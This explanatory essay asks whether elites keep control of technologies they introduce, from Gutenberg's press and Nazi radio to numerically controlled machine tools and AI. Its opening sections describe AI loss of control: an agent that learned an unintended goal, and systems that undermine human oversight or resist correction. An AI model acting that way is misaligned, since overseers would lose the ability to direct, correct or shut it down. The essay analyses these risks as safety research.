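# Do technological elites keep control of the technologies they introduce, from the printing press to AI?

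## What it means for an elite to control a technology

Technological elites are the people and organisations, states included, that fund, build, own or license a technology and so decide how it enters use. They include rulers who licensed printers, factory owners, governments that built nuclear weapons and companies that sell access to artificial intelligence (AI). Historians, economists and political theorists disagree about how much control these elites keep once a technology spreads. AI has sharpened the disagreement because a few companies and governments develop or back the leading systems, and those systems can increasingly carry out tasks without a person directing each step.

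### The steering argument and the fallibility argument

According to the steering argument, elites shape a new technology as it spreads and keep it serving their aims.

1. A technology needs money, infrastructure, standards and legal permission before it can spread widely, and few people can supply them.
2. Those who supply them set the terms on which everyone else uses the technology.
3. They choose terms that suit them, and the proceeds help them to keep their position.
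4. AI depends on these things at least as heavily as earlier technologies did.
5. Therefore AI will go on serving the people who introduce it.

An elite can control a technology without conspiring or giving daily orders. The political economist Susan Strange used the term "structural power" for the ability to shape the frameworks within which other people act, as opposed to winning particular decisions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) applies her idea to AI and locates power in finance, supply chains, cloud platforms, standards and regulation, as well as in the ownership of models and data. A hospital that builds its records system on a company's model may make every medical decision itself and still depend on that company's prices and rules. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that such advantages compound because a few powerful models become the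 base for countless applications, and it predicts a concentration of power that will be nearly impossible to reverse. This is a forecast, and the historical record has to show whether similar concentrations of power have lasted.

The fallibility argument is the reply that elites are error-prone, divided and under competitive pressure, so their control can fail.

1. Controlling a technology takes accurate information, sound decisions, sufficient resources and subordinates who cooperate.
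2. Elites are people and organisations who get these things wrong, quarrel and race one another.
3. AI developers cannot fully predict or control what their models will do.
4. An AI system that plans and acts could turn an ordinary mistake into one that its owner cannot undo.
5. Therefore AI may slip from its owners' hands, or from human direction altogether.

The claim about developers has good support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned synthesis of research (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent (a system that takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction) to collect a coin. During training the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. It had learned something other than what they intended, and its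 success in training had not revealed this. The report also warns that companies deploying AI may face pressure to spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop.

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the steering argument is about what will happen and the fallibility argument is about what could. Elites can make many mistakes and still come out on top, as the steering argument predicts, but the fallibility argument requires only one failure in a critical place. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) reports a warning from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson that "really bad" outcomes become possible when deluded technology leaders can impose their visions on society. This warning draws on both arguments, since such leaders have plenty of power over which technologies everyone else gets but are wrong about what those technologies will do.

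### Inventors, firms, investors and states

The phrase "the elite" misleadingly suggests a single actor. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how the "AI executive elite" writes about AI, examines fourteen texts by seven people, not counting one co-author. Four run AI businesses: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft. The other three, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja, are venture capitalists. The study leaves out Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk only because they had published nothing that met its criteria.

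That list includes no government officials, which is reasonable for a study of executives but would distort a history of control. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) cites the economist Mariana Mazzucato's argument that public investment largely produced the internet, satellite navigation, touchscreens and the research behind today's AI, while private firms captured almost all of the commercial exploitation. The inventors, the public that pays for the research and the company that owns the product can be three different parties. The heads of AI firms now also do much of the work of explaining to the public what AI is for. In his essay on the subject, Amodei treats the state mainly as a military and geopolitical instrument, according to *The Compulsory Imaginary*.

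Firms and states need each other, but they also compete. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) discusses both Strange's thesis that markets had become the masters of governments on many issues and the work of Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who study how states use corporate infrastructure as a weapon. On Farrell and Newman's account, the United States preferred to privatise the internet and exploit it, and its near monopoly on information flows gave it surveillance power over other states. Elites can also have different aims for a technology. An investor wants a return, a ministry may want secrecy, and an inventor may want the idea to spread. If a state seizes a firm's technology, the firm has lost control but an elite still has it. Such a seizure is evidence against the claim that a particular owner keeps control, but hardly any evidence against the claim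 that elites in general do.

### What control requires

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that much writing about losing control of AI never defines control. The paper defines it as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" and achieve them reliably, where a goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that somebody wants. This definition excludes outcomes that would have happened anyway, such as the sun rising when someone wants it to. It also excludes outcomes achieved by luck, such as winning the lottery.

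An elite can grow rich as a technology spreads without having steered it. To claim that the elite steered the technology, we need evidence that it aimed at the outcome, or something close to it, and had the means to bring it about.

Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control, including the ability to set goals and to drop them when circumstances change. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport, for example, will lose the holiday if they insist on the original plan instead of booking a later flight. A deadlocked parliament has a worse problem because it cannot set a goal at all.

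Control also requires sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, then repeating these steps because each intervention changes the situation. Any of these steps can fail. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her, but its software failed to correctly classify her as a pedestrian. In 1986 engineers correctly identified the risk that a seal on the space shuttle Challenger would fail in the cold, but managers under schedule pressure launched anyway, and the shuttle broke apart. The German army went round France's Maginot Line through Belgium because the line would have worked where it stood.

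Control also requires capacity, the means to meet whatever disturbances arise. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this requisite variety, and a heating system too weak for a blizzard lacks it. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do under its own rules, and only the latter helps when a disturbance occurs. For example, in 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so when an incident happened outside them, Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians.

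Finally, the parts of the system must be sufficiently aligned, meaning that by pursuing their own goals they also advance the goals of the whole. Wells Fargo was accused of rewarding its staff so strongly for opening additional accounts that they opened many fake ones. The number of accounts rose, but what the bank's managers wanted it to measure did not. In AI research, alignment has the related but narrower meaning of how closely a system's behaviour matches the goals its developers or users intend.

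Capacity and alignment often conflict. If a delivery company gives its drivers more discretion, they can cope with a closed road, but they can also do more things the company does not want. Similarly, an AI agent with wide permissions is more useful to its owner but can go wrong in more ways.

Nobody meets all four requirements perfectly. Goals are never certain, feedback loops fail, no system can counter every disturbance, and anyone who delegates hands over some power. Showing that a king or a company lacked total control therefore proves very little. The fallibility argument is convincing only if it identifies failures that affected the goals an elite cared about most and that the elite could not repair.

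Some theorists would abandon the concept of control. Watson and Brezovec (2025) hold that outsiders can only perturb a social system, never command it, and they describe control as a collapsing fantasy. Chin and colleagues reply that the alternative Watson and Brezovec propose, observing how a system works and then shaping its conditions, looks much like control by incentives and constraints. That seems right for a firm and its employees. It is harder to accept for a whole society, because the definition of control requires that someone reliably achieve their goals, and it is much easier to show that someone influences a society than that they do so reliably enough to get what they want.

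### Whose control, and at what level

Control always belongs to someone and applies at some level. A delivery company, for example, sets routes and deadlines and leaves the driving to the driver. If the driver steals the truck, the driver still controls the truck, but the company has lost control of the delivery. If the truck breaks down, the company can send another one and keep its promise to the customer. An organisation can also give up control at a low level to keep it at a higher one, as when a manager lets skilled staff find their own solution to a hard problem.

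Chin and colleagues express this in notation. Let *g* be a goal and *s* a system for pursuing it. The function *f*(*g*, *s*) returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. Someone is in control of *g* if at least one available *s* gives *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. A person can therefore be in control of *g* but not of another goal *h*, even when *h* is a sub-goal of *g*. This means we can only judge whether an elite kept control once we specify the goal.

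In their account of the Titanic, a single night's accident caused a loss of control at some levels but not at others. Had the iceberg ruptured four watertight compartments, the crew would have lost control of those compartments but probably still have reached New York. It ruptured five, and the captain lost the ship and his life, while the company failed in its goal of carrying its passengers safely. Some survivors still achieved their own goal of getting to America, though late and without their belongings.

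### Behaviour, access and effects

The goal in controlling a technology can concern at least three things, and people arguing about elites tend to switch between them. This report separates them to keep the historical cases comparable, though Chin and colleagues do not sort goals this way. Control of behaviour means that the technology does what its operator intends. Control of access means that its owner decides who can have it and use it. Control of effects means that its consequences for society are those its owner wanted.

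A car manufacturer has a great deal of control over how a car is built and how it drives. Its engineers choose the brakes, test them and replace faulty parts. Once the car is sold, the driver operates it, and a car that turns when the driver turns the wheel is working as it should, even on a journey the manufacturer would deplore.

A car manufacturer has less control over access. It sets the price, chooses its dealers and may hold patents, but it cannot easily stop a buyer from reselling the car or a competitor from offering a similar one. The state decides who may drive.

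A car manufacturer has even less control over the effects of cars. Cars let people live further from work, and they draw shops to main roads and fill land with parking. These effects depend on the choices of buyers, builders, planners and road authorities. A manufacturer can advertise and lobby for roads, but it has no reliable way to produce one kind of city and prevent another.

A defender of the steering argument can fairly reply that the manufacturer wanted sales, not any particular city, and that people buy more cars in a city where life is difficult without one. Judged by that goal, the manufacturer looks far more successful. But the defender still has to show that the manufacturer brought about the car-dependent city and did not merely profit from what others did for their own reasons. The reply also doesn't account for the congestion, or the parking charges and traffic restrictions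 that followed, which no manufacturer set out to get.

### Three things that "escape" can mean

When people say that a technology has escaped its makers, they may mean that a rival elite has acquired it, for example because another company copied it or another government stole the design. The original owner has then lost control of access, perhaps completely, but the steering argument still holds in its general form because an elite still controls the technology.

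People who say an elite has lost control of a technology may instead mean that control has passed to the public. In AI, this happens most plainly through open weights, when a developer publishes a model's learned parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. The elite then loses control over access, but not always its structural power, because the new users still need chips, electricity and often someone else's cloud platform.

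People who say a technology is out of control may also mean that it acts outside anyone's direction, as a car with no driver rolls until something stops it. Theories of autonomous technology, which treat technology as following its own course, mostly made a looser claim about whole societies. An AI system that pursued a goal against its owner's wishes and resisted correction would be outside human direction much more literally.

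In AI policy, "loss of control" refers only to this last case. Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation where at least one general-purpose AI system, meaning one that can perform a wide variety of tasks, runs "outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. For this to happen, the systems must be able to undermine human control and tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed them where they have the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some consider such scenarios implausible, while others take even human extinction seriously as an outcome.

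The safety report's wording has changed, and other official texts set different thresholds. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the previous year's edition of the report, which spoke of "no clear path to regaining control". It also quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, where the term covers risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code doesn't specify how difficult recovery must be, so it can cover much smaller failures. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) prefers the 2026 definition because it is narrow, and reserves the term for catastrophic and existential risks that call for their own kind of emergency response.

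*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed competing definitions of loss of control, found no agreed definition that policymakers could use, and proposed a three-level scale. Deviation does some harm and is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction. With this scale, an observer can record a small failure without dismissing it or treating it as the start of a catastrophe.

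Bengio and colleagues also confine their discussion to active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. They exclude passive loss of control, in which people rely so heavily on AI for important decisions that their own control weakens. Chin and colleagues count both kinds, along with cases where people lose control without any AI gaining it, such as when fabricated evidence overwhelms a court. If a foreign government steals a company's model and runs it, the company has lost control in Chin and colleagues' sense, but this isn't a loss of control in the policy sense, because that government controls the model.

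## Rulers, printing and radio, 1450 to 1945

### Printing and the Reformation

Johann Gutenberg built Europe's first press with movable type in Mainz in about 1450, and his printed Bible was on sale by 1455. He soon lost the business when his creditor and partner took the workshop from him (Fourie, *What is an Incunabulum?*). The printers he had worked with kept the technique to themselves for about a decade, partly by hiding which metals they mixed to make type. The technique then spread, and 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press by 1500 (Rubin 2012, *Printing and Protestants*).

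The Catholic Church was one of printers' biggest early customers. It ordered papal decrees, devotional works, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and indulgences, which were certificates that reduced the punishment due for sins. Churches damaged by war needed new service books, and many monasteries took printers in. Rome also saw some danger in printing, and in 1515 Pope Leo X ordered printers to get a church official's approval before publishing anything. But being a customer did not give the Church control over what else printers produced, and Rubin doubts that it could have suppressed printing even if it had wanted to. Universities were by then the main centres of learning, many of them were outside the Church's control, and they gave printers a guaranteed market.

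In 1517 Martin Luther, a friar who taught at Wittenberg in Saxony, attacked the Church over indulgences and other abuses. He first circulated his Ninety-five Theses privately, but printers in Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel soon published editions. Between 1517 and 1520 his 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies.

Books were expensive to transport and there was no copyright, so texts usually spread by being reprinted in the next town. A typical pamphlet ran to about eight pages. It was cheap, easy to hide and written to be read aloud to people who could not read. The Church therefore had almost no control over access, because if a bishop silenced one printer, others could still print the same pamphlet.

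Other elites often gained from the Church's losses. In many cities, councils or local princes welcomed the reformers because reform strengthened their position against the Church. Once a city had turned Protestant, its rulers generally stripped the clergy of their privileges and then confiscated or destroyed the Church's wealth. This transfer of power from the Church to city rulers is fairly good evidence for the steering argument in its general form, although the councils took advantage of printing's effects without having brought it to Europe or planned for it.

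### How much the press mattered

It is hard to tell how much of this the press caused. A rich and literate city might have acquired a press and turned Protestant without the press causing the conversion. Rubin tried to isolate the effect of the press with data on 756 cities in western and central Europe, of which 178 had a press by 1500. A simple comparison goes against the theory that the press helped spread Protestantism, since 29.8 per cent of the cities with a press were Protestant in 1600, compared with 35.1 per cent of those without one. But printers settled where their customers were, often in cities with a bishop or a university, and bishops' cities were slow to leave the Church.

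Rubin therefore adjusted for population, bishops, universities, trade links and political status. He also adjusted for distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a parallel movement. After these adjustments, cities with a press were 11 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600 than cities without one, which reversed the unadjusted result.

Such adjustments can only account for recorded differences between cities, and nobody recorded how many people in each city could read before printing arrived. So Rubin used distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning something that affected a city's chance of having a press but had no other connection with its religion. Printers learned the technique from one another, so presses spread outward from Mainz in rough circles, and a nearby city was more likely to get one whether or not its people were inclined towards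 reform. Rubin first predicted each city's chance of having a press from its distance to Mainz and its other characteristics, then estimated how far that predicted chance explained the city's religion.

| City Protestant by | Effect of a press, adjusted for recorded differences | Effect of a press, using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | 0.1 points (indistinguishable from zero) | 52.1 points |
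| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

These effects are very large, and they shrink over the century. According to Rubin, the press mattered most while the new ideas were first spreading, and politics, the arrival of presses in more cities and the Catholic recovery mattered more later. The abstract of the published version, Rubin (2014), gives only the last figure, "at minimum 29 percentage points" by 1600.

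We should trust the direction of the effect more than its size. The effect for 1530 appears only when the calculation includes distance from Mainz, so it depends on that distance having no other link to religion. Rubin found that distance did not predict which cities had bishops, were self-governing or were growing quickly, which makes other links less likely but cannot rule them all out. The 1530 estimate also uses only 200 cities, because it excludes regions where every city made the same choice. For 1600, the margin of error runs from about 1 point to about 56. When Rubin used a different statistical method, the results were weaker, and the estimate for 1600 was slightly negative, though not statistically significant.

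The data also show only whether a city had a press, not what it printed. The Church and its defenders printed too, so the figures measure the net effect of printing by all sides. In a rougher comparison based on pamphlets, 43 per cent of the German-speaking cities that produced religious pamphlets before 1530 had turned Protestant by that year, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. That gap could be due to chance, and it had virtually disappeared by 1600.

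### Bans, licences and Catholic printing

Rulers responded with prohibitions. In 1521 the Holy Roman Emperor, Charles V, outlawed Luther's writings across his lands. In January 1535, after Protestants had put up posters in Paris attacking the Mass, Francis I of France banned all printing, but suspended the ban within weeks. Pope Paul IV issued the first Index of Forbidden Books for the whole Church in 1559. Later popes revised the list, and the Church gave it up only in 1966.

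England relied on the printers' own interests to control the press. In 1557 Queen Mary I gave the Stationers' Company, the guild of London printers and booksellers, a near-monopoly of printing. This gave its members a commercial reason to hunt down unlicensed presses, which competed with their own. It also partly solved the problem of aligning the people who carry out a ruler's orders with the ruler. Licensing lasted, with interruptions, until Parliament let the law lapse in 1695.

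None of this stopped Protestantism in the sixteenth century. In Rubin's sample, 11 per cent of cities were Protestant in 1530 and 34 per cent in 1600. But in some territories rulers won back what they had lost. Many Austrian cities had turned Protestant by 1560 and were Catholic again by the end of the century. The Spanish Habsburgs, who ruled the Low Countries, burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555. They kept what is now Belgium but lost the Netherlands, where Protestantism became linked to the revolt against them. Rulers used soldiers and executioners as well as lists of banned books, so it is difficult to say what the lists achieved by themselves.

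Catholics also learned to use the press against their opponents. In Rubin's German data, Ingolstadt, a Catholic university town in Bavaria, produced the most religious pamphlets between 1560 and 1600, with 102. Wittenberg, which had led over the previous three decades with 50, produced 22. The figures come from the Bavarian State Library, which may have kept a larger share of Bavarian pamphlets than of others, so Ingolstadt's lead could be exaggerated.

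Even in the cities it kept, the Church did not get back the kind of public debate it had been used to. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2023), in *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire*, found that religious printing in everyday language instead of Latin rose sharply after 1517 in both Catholic and Protestant printing cities. Non-religious texts followed a similar pattern. The Church had recovered some control of access, but this did not let it control printing's effects. To answer Luther, its defenders had to address the same lay readers in German.

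### The Ottoman case

The Ottoman Empire is the usual example of a state that did keep out printing. Its rulers took up new military technology quickly but waited almost three centuries to permit printing in Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic characters. *The political economy of mass printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2012) attributes the difference to legitimacy, meaning people's acceptance that a ruler has the right to rule. Religious authorities supplied the sultan with legitimacy. Printing, unlike military technology, would have weakened those authorities and thereby reduced the sultan's net revenue, so he regulated it heavily.

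On this account, European rulers had less to lose from printing and little reason to stop it, because the arrangement by which the Church lent them legitimacy had broken down more than a century before Gutenberg. The Ottomans authorized printing in Arabic script in the eighteenth century, after finding other sources of legitimacy.

The historian Kathryn Schwartz questions part of what this theory is meant to explain. Many accounts claim that two Ottoman sultans banned printing outright. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces that claim to a rumour that began in early modern Europe. Nineteenth-century Ottomans adopted it, and twentieth-century historians turned it into accepted fact.

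*Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) quotes an early European report that the Ottomans would not print because they thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures in print, and that they refused public clocks for fear of weakening the muezzins, who call Muslims to prayer. This is thin evidence of a legal ban, because it is an outsider's description of an attitude. Pearse also mentions the historian John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that a supposed ban may only have stopped non-Muslims from printing in the language of the ruling Muslims. Jewish printers had worked in Istanbul since the fifteenth century, so the Ottomans did not ban printing presses altogether.

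Printing spread slowly in the Ottoman Empire even after the sultan permitted it. In 1727 Ahmed III issued a decree allowing Ibrahim Müteferrika to print. According to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, the decree listed as many as ten benefits of printing and predicted that books would "become numerous". But printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire began in earnest only in the nineteenth century. In Cairo, the first Ottoman city with a lasting print culture, the government began printing in the 1820s and private firms in the 1850s, alongside a long-established trade in handwritten books, as Schwartz describes in *Meaningful Mediums*.

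If the sultan's refusal had been the main obstacle, we would expect a rush of printing once he allowed it. The slow start suggests that copyists already met much of the demand, or that other people kept resisting after he stopped. Coşgel and colleagues' theory would hold even if the sultans heavily regulated printing rather than banning it, but it explains less of the delay if few people wanted to print. Schwartz objects more broadly that scholars who ask why the Ottomans did not print still expect that print "would revolutionize society", in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023). A society may leave a technology unused even when nobody has blocked it.

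### When rulers block a technology

Some rulers did block technologies, even though a technology that makes a country richer gives its ruler more to tax. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) attributes this to a "political replacement effect". New technology can enrich a ruler's rivals or upset the arrangements that keep him in power, and he can't collect taxes once he has lost it. He therefore has to multiply the revenue he would get by his chance of still being in power to receive it.

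Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler collects 100 without a new technology and 130 with it.

| Ruler | Without the technology | With the technology | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened | 100 × 0.90 = 90 | 130 × 0.65 = 84.5 | Blocks |
| Entrenched | 100 × 0.99 = 99 | 130 × 0.99 = 128.7 | Adopts |
| Likely to fall anyway | 100 × 0.30 = 30 | 130 × 0.25 = 32.5 | Adopts |

The threatened ruler turns down 30 per cent more revenue because the technology would reduce his security too much. He would accept it if his chance of survival stayed above about 0.69. The entrenched ruler risks nothing by adopting the technology, and the third ruler has little left to protect. Rulers are therefore most likely to block a technology when they are safe for now but could lose their position.

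In the model itself, the chances of survival depend on the citizens, who replace a ruler when they expect to be better off under a new one, after the cost of the upheaval. Three quantities matter:

- *α* is the factor by which the technology multiplies output, here 1.3.
- *μ* is the sitting ruler's advantage over a challenger, which is low when political competition is fierce.
- *γ*, which is at least 1, measures how much of that advantage the technology would destroy.

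The ruler's chance of survival is ½ + *μ* if he adopts and ½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1) if he refuses, and neither can go below 0 or above 1. The term *α* − 1 appears because refusal has a price: a successor would introduce the technology, so citizens have more reason to want one. The ruler adopts when

*α*(½ + *μ*) ≥ ½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1).

The threatened ruler's chances of 0.65 and 0.90 follow from *μ* = 0.15 and *γ* of about 4.67. A ruler with no advantage (*μ* = 0) has a 0.5 chance of survival if he adopts and 0.2 if he refuses. The weakest rulers in the model have a stronger motive to adopt than the one in the table, because refusing lowers their chance of survival. Once *μ* reaches ½, a ruler who adopts is certain to survive and gains nothing by refusing.

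Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why industry spread so unevenly in the nineteenth century. They describe the landed aristocracies of Britain and Germany as entrenched enough to accept it. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary feared that it would lead to their being replaced, and the Austro-Hungarian state came to believe that railways would spread revolution. Industrial output per head rose from 16 to 64 in Britain between 1800 and 1860, but only from 6 to 8 in Russia, on an index where Britain in 1900 is 100. Defeat in the Crimean War then made backwardness dangerous too, and Russia's rulers stopped resisting industry. Industry brought unrest to the cities and, in 1905, a revolution, as they had feared.

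Britain's landowners supported industrialisation even though it lowered the value of land. Their support also distinguishes this theory from the more familiar one that people block whatever would cost them money. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that an elite that expects to stay in power can use that power to claim a share of the gains, while one that expects to lose power can't rely on promises of compensation afterwards.

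Nobody can observe *μ* or *γ* directly, and it is easy to call a ruler threatened once we know that he resisted railways. The model also assumes that someone can block the new technology. An emperor could hold back railways in his territory, but no one in fifteenth-century Europe could have kept presses out of every city.

The model poses a problem for the steering argument. If elites welcome the technologies they expect to stay in power under and resist the rest, then many of the technologies they introduced will have served them well, even if they have little power to steer a technology once it has spread. The model also has a limitation, because its rulers know the odds accurately and real rulers don't. When the Church ordered its first printed indulgences, it had no way of estimating the chance that a friar would use printing against it sixty years later.

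### Radio in Germany

Broadcasting was much easier to control than printing. Anyone with a press could reprint a pamphlet, but a radio set could only receive broadcasts. Transmitters were few, large and expensive, and a government that held them decided what everyone within range could hear.

Control of German radio passed to an opposing government within a few years of radio becoming a mass medium, so its effects under the two governments can be compared. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared support for the Nazis in areas with and without access to radio. The government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, introduced political news that favoured it. While this news was on air, the Nazis' popularity grew more slowly in areas that could receive radio.

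Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the last competitive election followed on 5 March. In the five weeks between, the radio broadcast pro-Nazi material, and Adena and colleagues found that access to radio, which had earlier hurt the Nazis, now helped them. The sets and transmitters were largely the same, but different people now chose the programmes.

This is some of the best evidence for the steering argument, because the content moved opinion in the direction its controllers wanted, first against the Nazis and then in their favor. It is weaker evidence that any particular elite can keep control. The Weimar government controlled the transmitters, and its broadcasts slowed the growth of Nazi support as intended, but the Nazis were still the largest party in parliament by July 1932. When the republic's leaders lost the state, they also lost its radio, and their opponents inherited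 a working propaganda system.

The new regime promoted a cheap radio, the *Volksempfänger* or "people's receiver", so that more households could hear its programmes. But anyone with a set could also try to pick up foreign stations. The government made listening to foreign stations a crime in September 1939, though many Germans kept listening throughout the war.

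## Theories of who directs technology, from the factory to the 1980s

Whoever held Germany's radio transmitters decided what was broadcast. A factory owner has less control over his machines, because he chooses them but other people run them. Several twentieth-century theories of who directs technology grew out of cases like this, where one group chose a technology and another had to work or live with it.

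### Two ways to automate a machine tool

David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984), a history of automation in American metalworking after the Second World War, provides one of the most detailed cases. Noble wrote from a Marxist perspective and wanted to refute technological determinism, the view that technology follows a single path of its own and society has to adapt.

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts, including parts for other machines. Traditionally, a skilled machinist steered the tool with cranks and levers and judged the cut by sight, sound and touch. To automate this work, engineers had to put the instructions on tape, and by the early 1950s they had two ways to do it.

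In record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded its movements on tape. The machine then played back the tape to make copies. Engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated the method in 1947. It was accurate to a thousandth of an inch, as good as the machines then on sale that copied a part by tracing a template.

In numerical control, a programmer working from the blueprint described the part mathematically, calculated the cutting tool's path, and coded it as hundreds or thousands of instructions. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated the first machine in 1952. Noble compares record-playback to recording a pianist, and numerical control to punching the cards for an automatic loom. Record-playback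 needed a machinist for every new part, whereas numerical control was meant to do without the machinist's skill.

Numerical control won in large part because of military money. In an earlier essay, *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979), Noble reports that the military spent at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959. At first only one toolmaker invested its own money. Then the Air Force agreed to pay to buy, install and maintain more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories, and toolmakers' research spending rose eightfold between 1951 and 1957.

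There were technical reasons too. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts too complex for any machinist to cut by hand, so there was nothing to record. Record-playback also introduced small errors during both recording and playback. GE's engineers thought they could fix many of its faults, but they ran out of funds. The company showed the system mainly to toolmakers, who had little wish to make their existing designs obsolete, and small workshops that might have wanted it never heard of it.

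Noble puts most weight on a third reason, that managers wanted to take control of production away from machinists. In early 1946 a strike closed every GE plant in the country, and machinists were among the leaders of the union that called it. GE began its automation project soon afterwards without telling the union. Visitors to the demonstrations disliked record-playback because it left the machinist in charge of speeds and output. One visitor wanted a machine that would "do what I say, not what I do". A GE engineer who had worked with both systems told Noble that numerical control put management in charge of the machine, and asked why management shouldn't be.

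These remarks are good evidence of what some managers wanted, but weaker evidence that their wishes decided the outcome. Noble collected many of the remarks in interviews decades later, and the Air Force had destroyed records he needed. In the 1979 essay, he grants that the other reasons mattered and says he stresses control because most accounts leave it out. Reviewers were divided. According to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*, the historian Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but thought Noble had neglected economic explanations, and the labour historian David Brody accused him of dogmatism.

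The case for steering is stronger on control over who could use the technology. The Air Force made a programming language called APT the industry standard. APT could describe complicated shapes, but it needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers. Aircraft companies could afford these because the Air Force covered their costs. Most smaller firms could not afford them, and without APT they could not compete for military work. Noble estimates that the standard held back simpler languages for a decade.

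That advantage may not have lasted. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner, who ran a computerised tooling company, wrote that large aerospace firms had fewer than 10 per cent of the installed machines and that numerical control had become mainly a small workshop's tool. In another letter, James Fallows, a journalist who had praised Noble's history in his review, was unconvinced by the book's argument that automation almost inevitably strips workers of their skills.

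### Who ran the machines

Noble himself found that managers got much less from numerical control than they had hoped. They had expected to measure a worker's output by the running time of the tape, to hire unskilled operators, and to stop "pacing", the machinists' practice of agreeing among themselves how fast to work. But cutting tools wear down, castings vary, and metal bent by a clamp springs back when released. An operator who could not anticipate these problems and correct for them would ruin expensive parts or the machine.

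To make these corrections, operators needed a dial that overrode the programmed speed. They also used it to defy the company and set their own pace. Noble often found all the dials in a workshop turned to 70 or 80 per cent. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130 per cent. Others locked the dials, and then could not produce good parts.

At GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, managers insisted that operators of the new lathes were button-pushers and should be paid less than other lathe operators. The union struck for 28 days in early 1965 and won the higher rate. Production remained poor, and in 1968 the company tried the opposite approach in an experiment called the Pilot Program, in which operators worked without foremen, scheduled their own jobs and received a bonus. The union wanted to extend the program, but GE refused, and in 1975 the two sides agreed to phase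 it out. The company said that extending the bonus would cost too much, while a union official said that GE was losing control of its workforce.

According to Noble, output and quality then fell again, which he takes as proof that the company valued power above profit. His evidence does not prove this. He says only that he believes the programme paid for itself, and a company can end even a profitable scheme because it expects a larger version to lose money.

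In the Lynn case, elites kept some kinds of control over the technology but not others. GE chose the machines and could end the experiment, and its workers could do neither. But GE never reliably controlled the pace of work, which was one of its reasons for wanting the machines. The Air Force had paid for the machines to get more and better engine parts, but for years neither output nor quality improved.

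Noble also compares Lynn with a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, which had about as many workers, made similar products and used the same types of computerised machine. Managers at Lynn often locked the controls so that operators could not edit the programs, while operators at Kongsberg edited them routinely and a programmer approved the corrected tape. The Norwegian metalworkers' union had hired its own researchers to study the technology and had won the right to take part in decisions about it. Noble says that Kongsberg was unusual even for Norway, but it shows that the design of the machines did not determine who controlled them.

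Later figures are consistent with the importance he gives to bargaining power. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* found that industries more exposed to these tools between 1970 and 2010 produced more per worker and cut production jobs, but that union members were shielded from the losses. The figures do not show who set the pace of the remaining work.

### Bridges with a purpose

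In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Langdon Winner extended this kind of argument from factories to technology in general. He proposed that a technical object can be political in two ways. Someone may design or arrange it to settle a dispute in their favour, or it may require a particular form of authority no matter who owns it, as an atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command.

His best-known example of the first is the two hundred or so low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance. Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who built much of New York's infrastructure between the 1920s and the 1970s, made them low to keep buses out. Poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, would then find it harder to reach the beaches. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, *The Power Broker* (1974).

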